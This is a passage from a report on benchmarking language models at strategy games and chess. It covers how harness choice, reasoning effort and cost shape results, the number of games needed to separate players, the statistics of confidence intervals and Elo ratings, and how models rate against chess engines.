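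Adding the earlier moves to the prompt made both models blunder less often. Kolasani and colleagues counted a move as a blunder if Stockfish estimated that it cut the player's chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. o4-mini's blunder rate fell from 11.2% of moves to 1.6%, and Grok 3 Mini's fell from 9.1% to 3.5%. Yet o4-mini's score rose by only three points. A random mover seldom punishes a blunder, so the benefit might have been larger against a stronger opponent.

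The ablations did not include different wordings of the same instructions or today's strongest models, which may be less sensitive to format.

### One model in two harnesses

Some harnesses do much more than format a prompt. Zhang and colleagues ran models inside coding agents, programs that let a model use tools, keep notes and manage a long conversation. Their arena, DECE, sends the agent a view of the game and a numbered set of legal actions. The agent decides what to do before it returns a number. They call each combination of model, harness and settings a configuration.

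In the main study, 12 configurations played 480 three-player matches across ten strategy board games. Zhang and colleagues measured results by *pairwise placement score*, the share of opponents that a player finishes ahead of, with ties counted as half. An average player scores 50%. Three models appeared in two harnesses each, one of which was always OpenCode:

| Model | Other harness | Score there | Score in OpenCode | Difference (95% interval) |
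|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen Code | 70.2% | 58.3% | +11.9 (3.2 to 20.5) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DSH | 60.4% | 54.2% | +6.3 (−3.6 to 16.0) |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Codex | 75.4% | 75.6% | −0.2 (−9.3 to 8.6) |

Only the interval for Qwen3.8-Max excludes zero. Its advantage in Qwen Code varied by game, from +41.7 points in The Castles of Burgundy to −33.3 in Ark Nova. GPT-5.6-Sol's averages were nearly identical, but its results also varied by game, from 29.2 points in favour of Codex in Brass: Birmingham to 20.8 against it in Century: Spice Road. Each configuration played only 12 matches of each game, so some of this variation is noise.

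With Qwen3.8-Max, Qwen Code did better in all four games where players place pieces on a board and no information is hidden, by 29.7 points on average. In the other six games, the gains and losses cancelled out exactly. This may be a pattern, but Zhang and colleagues looked for it after noticing the model's strong results in those four games, so it needs a fresh test.

Another weakness of the main study is that the two versions of a model did not face the same opponents. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran two smaller studies of OpenCode and Qwen Code in Splendor and 7 Wonders, in which they fixed the starting seed, the seat and the opponents, and changed only the player under test. One study had nine matched pairs for each model in each game (72 matches), and the other had six (48 matches).

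| Study | Model | Game | OpenCode | Qwen Code | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 matches | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Splendor | 50.0% | 55.6% | +5.6 (−38.9 to 44.4) |
| 72 matches | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 Wonders | 66.7% | 61.1% | −5.6 (−38.9 to 27.8) |
| 72 matches | Qwen3.8-Flash | Splendor | 38.9% | 55.6% | +16.7 (−16.7 to 50.0) |
| 72 matches | Qwen3.8-Flash | 7 Wonders | 27.8% | 72.2% | +44.4 (11.1 to 77.8) |
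| 48 matches | Qwen3.8-Flash | Splendor | 25.0% | 33.3% | +8.3 (−25.0 to 41.7) |
| 48 matches | Qwen3.8-Flash | 7 Wonders | 16.7% | 33.3% | +16.7 (−25.0 to 58.3) |
| 48 matches | Qwen3.8-Max | Splendor | 33.3% | 91.7% | +58.3 (50.0 to 75.0) |
| 48 matches | Qwen3.8-Max | 7 Wonders | 75.0% | 83.3% | +8.3 (−25.0 to 50.0) |

Seven of the eight differences favour Qwen Code, but most of the intervals are too wide to be conclusive. The result for Qwen3.8-Max in Splendor looks much more precise than it is because of how Zhang and colleagues computed the intervals. They resampled the matched pairs, and Qwen Code led by either 50 or 100 points in all six, so no resample could average below 50. By a simple test, the probability of getting six out of six by chance is about 3%, or 12.5% after correcting for the four comparisons in that study. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a strong local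 contrast that needs replication.

Changing the harness might also reverse a ranking. Averaged over the two games in the 72-match study, DeepSeek V4 Flash led Qwen3.8-Flash by 58.3% to 33.3% in OpenCode but trailed by 58.3% to 63.9% in Qwen Code. The interval for the change in the gap, from −5.6 to 69.4 points, just includes zero.

### Reasoning effort, limits and cost

Many providers let users set a reasoning model's *effort*, which controls roughly how much it writes to itself before answering. More effort usually means better moves and a larger bill. Kolasani and colleagues measured both for o4-mini:

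| Effort | Tokens per move | Cost per game | Score against a random mover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 680 | $0.53 | 70.9% (74 games) |
| Medium | 2,156 | $1.11 | 84.3% (159 games) |
| High | 5,695 | $2.71 | 96.1% (38 games) |

A model's name doesn't fully describe the player without its effort setting. These settings are hard to compare across companies because each provider defines its own levels. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-Sol at "xhigh" and Qwen3.8-Max at "max", which may allow different amounts of reasoning.

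Time limits work against models that reason at length. LLM Chess allowed ten minutes per reply, and OpenAI's reasoning models sometimes exceeded this at higher reasoning effort. Kolasani and colleagues excluded timed-out games against the random mover but counted those against a chess engine as losses. Raising the limit did not solve the problem. BotzoneBench allowed five minutes per decision. Li and colleagues replayed games that ended in technical errors and discarded any that failed twice. They left out Qwen3-235B-Thinking altogether because it often wrote tens of thousands of tokens late in a mahjong game and ran out of time. Game Arena allows an hour for each poker action.

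A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the record of a long game may not fit. Game Arena starts a new history every 100 hands in its poker matches, partly for this reason. In Werewolf, if the record becomes too long, the harness keeps the most recent 75% and cuts again if necessary. The model may then lose an early accusation or promise that matters later.

The average cost of a move ranges from a fraction of a cent to most of a dollar. In LLM Chess, Qwen2.5-Max, which is not a reasoning model, made nearly 100 moves per game at a cost of about 13 cents, or a little over a tenth of a cent per move. OpenAI's o3 at medium effort made about 20 moves per game at a cost of $7.36, or roughly 37 cents per move. In DECE, dividing the total cost by the number of recorded decisions gives about 1.5 cents for GPT-5.6-Luna and 27 cents for GPT-5.6-Sol, both run in Codex. These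 figures use list prices from August 2026.

The harness also affects cost. Qwen3.8-Max cost about 24 cents per decision in OpenCode and 77 cents in Qwen Code, or an average of $14.98 and $47.99 per game. Token use was only 31% higher in Qwen Code, at 76 million per game compared with 58 million. Most of those tokens were text that the provider had already processed in an earlier call, for which it charges an eighth of the normal input price. Qwen Code's higher bill must therefore include many more tokens at full price, either new input or the model's own output. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored better in DSH than in OpenCode and also cost less, at $6.42 per game against $9.52.

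### Is the match testing the model or the harness?

The DECE averages suggest that scores depend more on the model than on the harness. Six models played in OpenCode, and their scores ranged from 16.0% for Qwen3.7-Plus to 75.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol, a spread of about 60 points, although their effort settings also differed. Moving the same model to another harness changed its average by 12 points at most. The harness is a greater concern when two models have similar scores or when the evidence comes from a single game.

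Zhang and colleagues respond by testing each configuration as a whole. This makes sense for choosing a product, since nobody uses a model without some software around it. Someone deciding between GPT-5.6-Sol in Codex and Qwen3.8-Max in Qwen Code needs to know how well each combination works, and has little use for an estimate of the model alone.

That answer does not help much with claims about reasoning. Many test harnesses, including the one in LLM Chess, exist only to run the test, so a buyer learns nothing from their quirks. A result for a whole configuration also does not show which part caused it. Zhang and colleagues did not vary memory, tools and planning separately, so they cannot explain why Qwen3.8-Max did better in Qwen Code. If a model loses to a simple bot in one harness, the cause could be poor strategy or a board format that it misreads. If it keeps losing after researchers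 change the format, supply the legal moves and allow more time, poor strategy becomes the more likely explanation.

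## How many games it takes to tell two players apart

A player that wins 12 games out of 20 may be stronger than its opponent or just lucky. An evenly matched player would win 12 or more about a quarter of the time. Playing more games reduces the role of luck, but each move by a language model costs money, which limits how many games researchers can afford.

### Why samples are small

Each move takes at least one call to the model, and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, report the cost of 147,015 games between 39 models on Google's Game Arena platform. Dividing the total for each game by the number played gives these averages, which include both players:

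| Game | Turns per player | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a pool of items | 4 | $0.56 |
| Four in a Row | 12 | $3.62 |
| Chess | 42 | $8.26 |
| Poker, 100 hands | 258 | $34.82 |

Detecting a modest advantage reliably takes about 780 games, which at these prices would cost $6,400 for one pair of chess players and $4.8 million for all 741 pairs of 39 models. A game against a program costs about half as much. Slow reasoning is less of an obstacle than cost because games can run in parallel, but the reasoning in a single game can still be very long. Grok 4.7 wrote about 30,000 tokens per chess move, or more than a million in a game of average length.

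Most researchers therefore settle for far fewer games. *ORAK* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 12 video games, matches seven models against each other at the strategy game StarCraft II, with one game per pair. *DSGBench* (2025) uses ten matches per scenario in six strategy games, against built-in programs or GPT-4o mini. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) uses 100 games per pairing, but its games, tic-tac-toe, Nim and Connect Four, are short.

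| Source and game | Number of games | 95% interval if half are wins |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, StarCraft II | 1 per pair of models | Not applicable |
| Müller and Müller, Cattle Trade | 4 per model and line-up | 15% to 85% |
| Zhang and colleagues, hand-designed players | 6 per program and board game | 19% to 81% |
| *DSGBench* | 10 per scenario | 24% to 76% |
| Kolasani and colleagues, chess | 30 per opponent | 33% to 67% |
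| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, chess | 40 per pair of models | 35% to 65% |
| *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* | 100 per pairing | 40% to 60% |

As the last column shows, some of these samples are too small to establish much by themselves. Researchers often pool samples, as Müller and Müller did when they combined seven line-ups into 28 games per model. The number of games needed also depends on the purpose. Kolasani and colleagues used 30 games against a random mover as an inexpensive way to find the models worth testing against a chess engine, not to rank them precisely.

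### The range behind a win rate

A *confidence interval* is the range of true win rates compatible with a result. A method for 95% intervals should produce ranges that include the true value about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples. If a player wins a share *p* of *n* games, the interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

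where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. In Cattle Trade, Gemini 3 Flash won 19 of its 28 games against three hand-designed programs, so *p* is 0.679 and *z*²/*n* is 0.137. The top line comes to 0.747 ± 0.186. Dividing by 1.137 gives 0.657 ± 0.164, or about 49% to 82%.

An average player wins 25% of its games at a table of four. Gemini 3 Flash's whole interval is above that, so it was almost certainly better than average at those tables. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite won none of its 28 games. Its interval runs from 0% to 12%, so it was almost certainly worse than average, though it might still win one game in ten. DeepSeek V3.2 won three games, and its interval runs from 4% to 27%, so 28 games are not quite enough to rule out that it was average.

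The more familiar formula, *p* ± *z* · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), fails when a player wins every game or none. It gives 0% ± 0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but 28 losses don't prove that the model could never win. Park and colleagues report a similar figure, 100.0 ± 0.0, for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro against StarCraft II's built-in programs, but their second number is the spread between individual games, not a margin of error. The spreads for other models imply that each model played four games.

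Four wins in four games are weak evidence. The Wilson interval extends down to 51%. The stricter exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval extends down to 40%, because a player with a true win rate of 40% wins four in a row 2.6% of the time. GPT-5 won only one of its four games, but this difference could also be luck. If two equally strong players each played four games and won five in total, one of them would have won four about 14% of the time.

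Comparing two models through their results against the same programs is harder than comparing one model with a fixed baseline, because luck affects both sets of results. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite won 14 of its 28 Cattle Trade games, five fewer than Gemini 3 Flash. The difference is 18 percentage points, with an interval from about −8 to +43. Both models did better than average at those tables, but the games are too few to show which is stronger.

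### Planning the number of games

Researchers can work out beforehand how many games they need, a calculation called *power analysis* that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for language-model tests. *Power* is the probability that a test will detect a difference that really exists, and a common target is 80%. For a player whose true win rate is *p*, the number of games needed to distinguish it from an even match is roughly

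*n* = ((0.98 + 0.84 · √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5))²

The 0.98 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. If the true win rate is 60%, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39. Dividing it by 0.1 and squaring the result gives about 194 games.

| True win rate | Difference in Elo points | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35 | about 780 |
| 60% | 70 | about 195 |
| 70% | 147 | about 47 |
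| 80% | 241 | about 20 |

Halving one player's advantage over the other roughly quadruples the number of games needed to detect it. The 40 chess games that each pair plays in Game Arena are enough to detect a true win rate of about 72%, but usually too few to detect a smaller one. A draw adds less random variation than a win or a loss, so if half the games between two equal players are draws, the same precision takes about half as many games as it would with no draws.

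Comparing two models of similar strength through their results against a fixed opponent takes more games than a direct match between them. If one model would score 50% against a program and the other 55%, detecting the difference takes nearly 1,600 games for each model, or about four times as many in total as a direct match. A game against a program costs half as much as a game between two models, so the total cost roughly doubles.

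### The error in an Elo rating

Elo ratings inherit the same uncertainty. When a player faces opponents with known ratings, the standard error of its own rating, which measures how much the estimate would vary if the games were repeated, is

SE = 1 / √(Σ *E*(1 − *E*) · (ln 10 / 400)²)

where *E* is the player's expected score in each game and the sum covers all its games. Kolasani and colleagues use this formula for their chess ratings. In an even match, *E*(1 − *E*) is 0.25, so 30 games add up to 7.5. The square root of 7.5 is 2.74, and ln 10 / 400 is 0.00576, which makes the standard error about 63 points. The 95% interval is 1.96 times that on either side, or ±124 points. Reducing it to ±62 takes 120 games.

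Uneven matches provide less information. If a player's expected score is 90%, 30 games leave an interval of about ±207 rating points, because a much stronger player would also win nearly all of them. A model that wins all 30 games has no finite rating estimate. Kolasani and colleagues therefore tested their strongest models against an engine at several skill levels. Their formula treats the engine's ratings as exact, so the stated interval does not include any error in those ratings.

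In the Game Arena chess tournament of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, each of 11 models played about 400 games. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was rated 1325 (interval 1217 to 1428) and Gemini 3 Flash Preview 1297 (1205 to 1405). These intervals overlap so much that the order of the top two is unclear. They are wide partly because the scale sets the lowest-rated model, DeepSeek V3.2, at zero, so uncertainty about its strength adds to the uncertainty in every other rating.

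A confidence interval accounts only for luck in the games. When Plomecka and colleagues expanded their leaderboard from 23 models to 39, GPT-5.5's rating fell from 311 to 284, and the two intervals did not overlap. Only the opponents and results had changed; the model and its harness were the same. Claude Opus 4.6's rating rose from 46 to 147 after an update to its harness, though the interval around its first rating was only about ten points on either side.

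### Getting more from each game

The easiest improvement is to have each player move first in half the games. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* has each player move first in 50 of its 100 games because, with perfect play, the first player wins Connect Four but loses Nim from the paper's starting position. Plomecka and colleagues report that the first player won 61.6% of 2,424 games of Dark Hex, a board game with hidden stones. At that rate, a model that always went first would appear about 80 Elo points stronger than an equal opponent.

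The more players a game has, the more ways there are to assign them to seats or sides. *Digital Player* (2025) tested four versions of an agent in a strategy game with four civilizations, which allows 24 assignments of agents to civilizations. The study used all 24 in 50 matches, but using each equally often would have required a multiple of 24, such as 48 or 72. Balancing was simpler in Zhang and colleagues' three-player matches, where each hand-designed program played six matches of a game, two in each seat. They also gave the three programs the same opponents and *seeds*, the numbers that determine shuffles and other random events, so that none had an easier schedule.

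In a *duplicate match*, two players play the same deal twice, swapping seats the second time. Each player gets the cards the other had in the first game, which cancels out much of the luck. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used this method in two-player Texas Hold'em. They shuffled the decks for each block of 100 hands in advance and had each pair of models play the block twice, swapping seats and cards. Both players started every hand with 100 big blinds (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), so an early win did not give anyone a bigger stack later.

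Ten models played one another in 45 pairs. Each pair played 10,000 deals twice, which made 900,000 hands in all and 180,000 for each model. GPT-5.2 won an average of 47 big blinds per 100 hands, with an interval from 40 to 54. OpenAI's o3 won 30 (22 to 38) and Grok 4 won 27 (15 to 39), so even this many hands did not separate second place from third. According to Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, an earlier tournament, PokerBattle, had about 3,800 hands per model. With that few hands, o3's margin of error would have grown from 8 big blinds per 100 hands to about 55, more than the difference between first place and sixth.

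Duplicate matches do not remove all the luck. The models receive the same cards but bet differently, so they soon face different situations. Plomecka and colleagues found that treating mirrored games as pairs made the intervals about 10% narrower in poker and 12% narrower in bargaining. Without pairing, the same precision would take roughly a quarter more games. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites larger gains in ordinary question tests, where comparing two models question by question can be several times more powerful than comparing their averages.

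### Counting matches, not moves

Hands in the same block of poker are not independent, because the models can see earlier hands and adapt to them. Treating them as independent usually makes the result look too precise. If the results of any two hands in a block of 100 had a correlation of only 0.02, 20,000 hands would carry about as much information as 6,700 independent ones. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a statistics library for model tests, standard errors that allow for such grouping can be more than three times as large as the usual ones.

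The usual remedy is to resample whole matches, a form of the *bootstrap*. A program draws matches at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as were played. It recalculates the score, repeats the process hundreds of times, and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues resampled blocks of poker hands this way, and Zhang and colleagues resampled complete board-game matches. The method is unreliable with very few matches, such as Qwen3.8-Max's six matched pairs in Splendor.

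A finer measure than win or loss can also provide more information per match. Researchers can count chips in poker, and at larger tables they can use the pairwise placement score. However, a finer measure may reward something other than winning matches. In the poker tournament, Grok 4 had the third-highest winnings but a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the weakest player, and large margins like that raised its average. Its third place depends on ranking players by chips rather than by matches won.

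Chess engines can score every move, which gives dozens of observations per game. But these scores are not independent, and they may not predict results against a weak opponent. For example, o4-mini's results against a random mover hardly improved when it blundered less.

### Spending games on close pairs

A tournament with the same number of games for every pair wastes many of them on foregone conclusions. Plomecka and colleagues built a scheduler that reduces the number as the order of a pair becomes clear. About every four minutes, it fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results so far. Like Elo, this model gives each player a strength and predicts results from the differences. The scheduler then calculates its confidence *q* that it has a pair in the right order:

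*q* = Φ(|*d*| / *s*)

Here *d* is the estimated difference in strength, *s* is its standard error, and Φ converts their ratio into a probability using the normal distribution. A confidence of 0.5 means that either player is equally likely to be the stronger one. Up to a confidence of 0.95, the pair keeps its full allowance of games. Above that, it keeps a share of 1 − *x*³, where *x* is (*q* − 0.95)/0.05. For example, the pair keeps 78% of its allowance at a confidence of 0.98 and 49% at 0.99. If new results lower the confidence, the allowance rises again.

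By November 2026, the scheduler had used 147,015 games, 61.7% fewer than the 384,200 that full allowances would have required. The games cost $1.44 million instead of $3.81 million. Pairs within 40 Elo points of each other used 95.6% of their allowance, compared with 15.5% for pairs at least 500 points apart.

The saving is overstated for two of the ten games, which are played in teams of two. The scheduler counted each match in those games as four results, one for every pairing of opponents, and so reached high confidence too early. In simulations of Word Association, one of the two team games, counting each match once reduced the saving from 79.6% to 69.2%. It also reduced the share of confident orderings that were wrong from 1.68% to 0.26%. The saving across the other eight games was 61.9%. Across all ten, it would have been 53.3% even if every pair in the two team games had played its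 full allowance of matches.

Checking the results repeatedly and stopping as soon as they look convincing makes it more likely that they are due to luck. Plomecka and colleagues tested for this in simulated tournaments with known strengths, and 99.87% of the pairs above 0.95 confidence were in the right order. They also replayed a complete chess tournament of 6,120 games between 18 models. The scheduler needed 1,462 games on average and put 98.9% of pairs in the same order as the full tournament. When the same number of games was spread evenly, 97.9% of pairs were in that order. An even spread needed about 2.5 times as many games to match the scheduler's overall ranking.

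The scheduler's ratings were slightly further from those of the full tournament than the ratings from evenly spread games were. It also put the full tournament's runner-up first in 77.5% of the replays, compared with 47.0% for the even spread. The second result may not matter much, because the full tournament separated the top two by only 7 Elo points, with an interval from −62 to +67.

Telling two nearly equal players apart takes many games, however the games are scheduled. On the November leaderboard, which combines all ten games, the intervals separated about 690 of the 741 pairs of models but only 11 of the 38 pairs ranked next to each other.

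### Many comparisons and selective reporting

A 95% interval misses the true value about one time in 20, so a large table of results will usually contain some misses. Zhang and colleagues published 120 intervals, one for each of 12 configurations in ten board games, and warned that the 95% applies to each interval separately. About six of the 120 should miss. The Bonferroni correction reduces this number by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. For 120 comparisons, it makes every interval about 1.8 times as wide, and narrowing the intervals to their original width takes more than three times as many games.

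The top scorer among many players is especially likely to have been lucky. Suppose 20 models are exactly as strong as a program and each plays 30 games against it. The best of them will score about 67% on average. If a paper reported only that model's result, readers would see a clear victory over the program. In a second set of games, the same model would probably score around 50%.

Researchers who choose a prompt or harness based on a few games may also pick one that was merely lucky. For each game, Park and colleagues chose the prompting method that worked best with GPT-4o and then used it for all models. In StarCraft II, GPT-4o scored 50%, 0%, 50% and 100% with four methods. They chose the last and reported the same 100% as GPT-4o's score in the main comparison. If each method had a 50% chance of winning each game, at least one of the four would win all four of its games about 23% of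 the time. The choice may have been right, but new games are needed to confirm GPT-4o's score. The comparison also favours GPT-4o because the method was chosen for that model.

Researchers can avoid much of this by choosing the prompt on one set of games and testing it on another, and by deciding the number of games and the main measure beforehand. Publishing every game also helps, because others can then check details that the summary figures leave out. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues released the complete records of their tournaments.

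### When a few games are enough

Small samples are a problem mainly when the players are close. If two players are evenly matched, one of them will win all of six games only 3% of the time. In a four-player game, an average player would win three in a row only 1.6% of the time. Showing that a player is worse than average takes more games, because even an average player loses most of the time. The probability that an average player loses every game drops below 2.5% only after 13 games. For 28 games, the number Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite lost, it is about 1 in 3,000.

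In two-player games, o3 won all 30 of its games against a random mover, which puts its true win rate at 89% or more. This is enough to conclude that it plays better than chance. Another 700 games would only help estimate how much better, and games against a stronger opponent would be more informative.

All these calculations assume that the games are independent. If a program always makes the same move in the same position and the model's moves vary little, 30 games of chess may be close to one game played 30 times. Shuffled cards prevent this in Cattle Trade, but chess always starts from the same position. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues noticed that their models all favoured the same opening, the Sicilian Defence, so they ran a second tournament from 20 different opening positions. The ranking stayed the same except that the two Gemini models at the top swapped places.

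## Chess against engines

The strongest general language models of late 2026 play chess at about the level of a club player, far below a full-strength engine. The newest ratings come from *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, an online leaderboard that rates models on the scale used by the chess site Lichess. GPT-6 Astra at high effort is rated 1996 after 61 games, with a 95% interval from 1895 to 2096. Gemini 4 Carbon, released in November, ranks first at 2243, but after only 13 games its interval is more than 400 points wide.

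| Player | Released | Rating (95% interval) | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eubos, an engine | – | 2357 (fixed) | 64 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | November 2026 | 2243 (2038 to 2449) | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, medium | February 2026 | 2037 (1923 to 2152) | 60 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, medium | October 2026 | 2025 (1902 to 2148) | 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | September 2026 | 1996 (1895 to 2096) | 61 |
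| Claude Fable 5.2, high | November 2026 | 1867 (1637 to 2098) | 11 |
| Maia-1900, a neural network | – | 1816 (fixed) | 262 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1643 (1545 to 1741) | 118 |
| Maia-1100, a neural network | – | 1628 (fixed) | 537 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1334 (1079 to 1589) | 27 |
| Random mover | – | 400 (fixed) | 2,003 |

The models play one another and the four anchors, which are players with fixed ratings. Glicko-2, a system like Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is, converts the results into ratings. Lichess ratings tend to be higher than those of FIDE, the international chess federation. The leaderboard lists estimated FIDE ratings of about 1763 for GPT-6 Astra and about 2132 for Gemini 4 Carbon, based on survey data on players who have both kinds of rating.

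Ratings are least certain at the top of the scale. Eubos has won 63 of its 64 games and drawn the other, so its results give little information about how far below it the other players are. Ratings above 1816 must therefore depend mostly on games against Maia-1900 and between models. The leaderboard's developer expects the models to do worse against people, who are better at finding and exploiting a repeated weakness.

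### A random mover as the opponent

Most models of 2025 and earlier were much weaker. LLM Chess, published by Kolasani and colleagues in December 2025, tested 44 models in 30 games each, always as Black, against an opponent that moved at random. The 15 reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, and the other 29 won 0.7%.

| How the games ended | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
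| The model gave checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Draw | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| The random mover gave checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| The model failed to return a valid action | 24.4% | 71.9% |

These averages overstate both groups' performance because they leave out 35 models that lost every game through invalid replies. One of the 35 was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model.

A model can also score close to 50% without winning a game, because a draw counts as half a point and games stop after 100 moves by each side. Qwen2.5-Max drew 29 of its 30 games and won none, for a score of 48%. It ranks above DeepSeek-R1, which scored 32% with seven wins by checkmate, five draws and 18 losses through invalid replies.

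A language model can play competent chess without reasoning training. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which has none, rates about level with Maia-1100 on the Lichess-scale leaderboard and costs under four cents per game. The ordinary GPT-3.5 Turbo rates −500 there. The Instruct model was built to continue text rather than hold a conversation, and it can continue a list of chess moves as it would other text. An earlier analysis concluded that its play relied on memorized patterns.

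Kolasani and colleagues also had Stockfish check individual moves in some of the games. They converted its evaluation into a chance of winning with a formula from Lichess:

winning chance = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × *c*))

where *c* is the player's advantage in hundredths of a pawn. Below the 30-point threshold for a blunder, a move that lowers the chance by 20 to 30 percentage points is a mistake, and one that lowers it by 10 to 20 is an inaccuracy.

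| Share of moves | GPT-4.1 mini | o4-mini, low effort | o4-mini, medium effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunders | 31.3% | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| Mistakes | 8.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Inaccuracies | 13.4% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Stockfish's first choice | 4.1% | 10.8% | 19.5% |

Over a 40-move game, GPT-4.1 mini would blunder about 12 times and o4-mini at medium effort once or twice. However, the formula gives little weight to errors in lopsided positions. Losing a rook (five pawns) in a level position cuts the winning chance from 50% to 14%, which counts as a blunder. Losing a queen (nine pawns) when 18 pawns ahead cuts it only from 99.9% to 96.5%, which does not even count as an inaccuracy. A model that is far ahead of an opponent making random moves can therefore play carelessly and still have a low blunder rate.

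### Turning scores against Komodo Dragon into a rating

Kolasani and colleagues then tested eight configurations of the better models against Komodo Dragon 1. Like current Stockfish, Dragon combines a hand-written search with a neural network that evaluates positions. It has 25 skill levels, and its developers estimate that level 1 plays at about 250 on chess.com's rating scale and that each further level adds 125 points.

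Under the Elo system, a player rated *R* facing an opponent rated *R*ᵢ has an expected score of

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵢ − *R*)/400))

Kolasani and colleagues treat Dragon's ratings as exact and find the rating *R* at which the model's expected scores add up to its actual total. OpenAI's o3 at low effort scored 122.5 points in 197 games, which gives a rating of 723. They then add 35 because the models always had Black, a slight disadvantage, for a result of 758, plus or minus about 65.

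The average chess.com player is rated 611, and o3 was the only model in the engine matches to exceed that. Magnus Carlsen had the highest rating on the site, 2839. A player that chose moves at random was rated −122 after thousands of games against the lower levels of Dragon.

A single rating does not describe o3's results well. The table compares o3's score at each level with the score that a rating of 758 predicts, and shows the rating calculated from each level alone.

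| Dragon level | Dragon's rating | o3's score | Predicted score | Rating from this level alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 81.8% | 94% | 546 |
| 2 | 375 | 72.7% | 88% | 580 |
| 3 | 500 | 75.8% | 78% | 733 |
| 4 | 625 | 68.2% | 64% | 792 |
| 5 | 750 | 71.9% | 46% | 948 |
| 10 | 1375 | 3.0% | 2% | 808 |

Dragon's rating rises by 500 points from level 1 to level 5, but o3's score fell by only ten percentage points. At levels 1, 2 and 5, o3's score was more than two and a half standard deviations from the prediction, with about 33 games per level, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. Grok 3 Mini at high effort shows the same pattern. Its overall rating of about 455 predicts a score of 73% at level 1 and 13% at level 5, but it scored 51.5% and 25.0%.

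The lower levels of Dragon may be closer in strength than the official estimates suggest, at least against language models. Alternatively, the models may lose a share of their games through their own mistakes, however weakly the opponent plays. Either way, o3's rating of 758 depends on the choice of levels. Games at levels 6 to 9, where its score must have fallen sharply, would have measured its strength better than more games at levels 1 and 2.

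Timeouts at high effort complicate the results for OpenAI's models. In the table of scores by level, o4-mini at high effort scores 61.1% against level 1 over 27 games, but it started 33 games and six timed out. Counting those six as losses, as the rule for engine games requires, would lower its score to 50.0%.

Newer models soon improved on these results. In September 2025, Saplin, who co-wrote the paper, reported in *Can LLMs Play Chess?* that GPT-5 could play reasonable chess and beat an average chess.com player.

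### Maia, an imitation of amateur players

Researchers who want an opponent of ordinary human strength often use Maia, a family of neural networks, each trained to predict the moves of amateurs in online games. Because Maia learned from human play, a language model that loses to it has not lost to a hand-designed algorithm. Maia-1100 is named for the rating of the players it imitates, but it plays at about 1600 on Lichess, roughly the level of an average player there.

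*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025; presented at ACL in July 2026) tested 13 language models in more than 800 games. None of them beat the engine Maia-1100. Each player's rating started at 1500 and rose or fell with each result. Apart from the two programs, all the players rated below could reason before moving.

| Player | List of legal moves | Rating (95% interval) | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
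| Maia-1100 | No | 2220 (2058 to 2382) | 44 |
| o3 | No | 1948 (1793 to 2101) | 28 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | Yes | 1830 (1729 to 1929) | 60 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | No | 1743 (1612 to 1873) | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 1819 (1659 to 1979) | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 1616 (1469 to 1762) | 28 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 1686 (1588 to 1784) | 182 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 1623 (1525 to 1721) | 106 |
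| Random mover | Yes | 1524 (1425 to 1621) | 284 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 1335 (1205 to 1463) | 32 |
| Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct | Yes | 1009 (800 to 1218) | 30 |

Several models rated below the random mover, but only Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct did so by a margin that chance cannot easily explain. It did poorly because it had trouble following the format and the rules. When Liu and colleagues gave it 1,000 positions with the legal moves listed, it chose a legal move only 59.3% of the time.

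Illegal moves do not account for the gap between o3 and Maia-1100. In the same 1,000 positions, o3 chose a legal move 98.0% of the time without being given a list of legal moves. It chose one of Stockfish's top three moves in 62.0% of positions, compared with 78.3% for Maia-1100 and 14.8% for a random mover. Liu and colleagues also tested the players on 1,008 Lichess puzzles, which require finding every move of a winning sequence. Maia-1100 solved 74.6% of them, o3 solved 55.6%, and every other language model solved less than 15%.

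The finding that language models cannot beat Maia-1100 is out of date. ChessArena tested models from 2025 or earlier, and several newer ones rate well above Maia-1100 on the Lichess-scale leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra's entire rating interval is also above the rating of the stronger Maia-1900.

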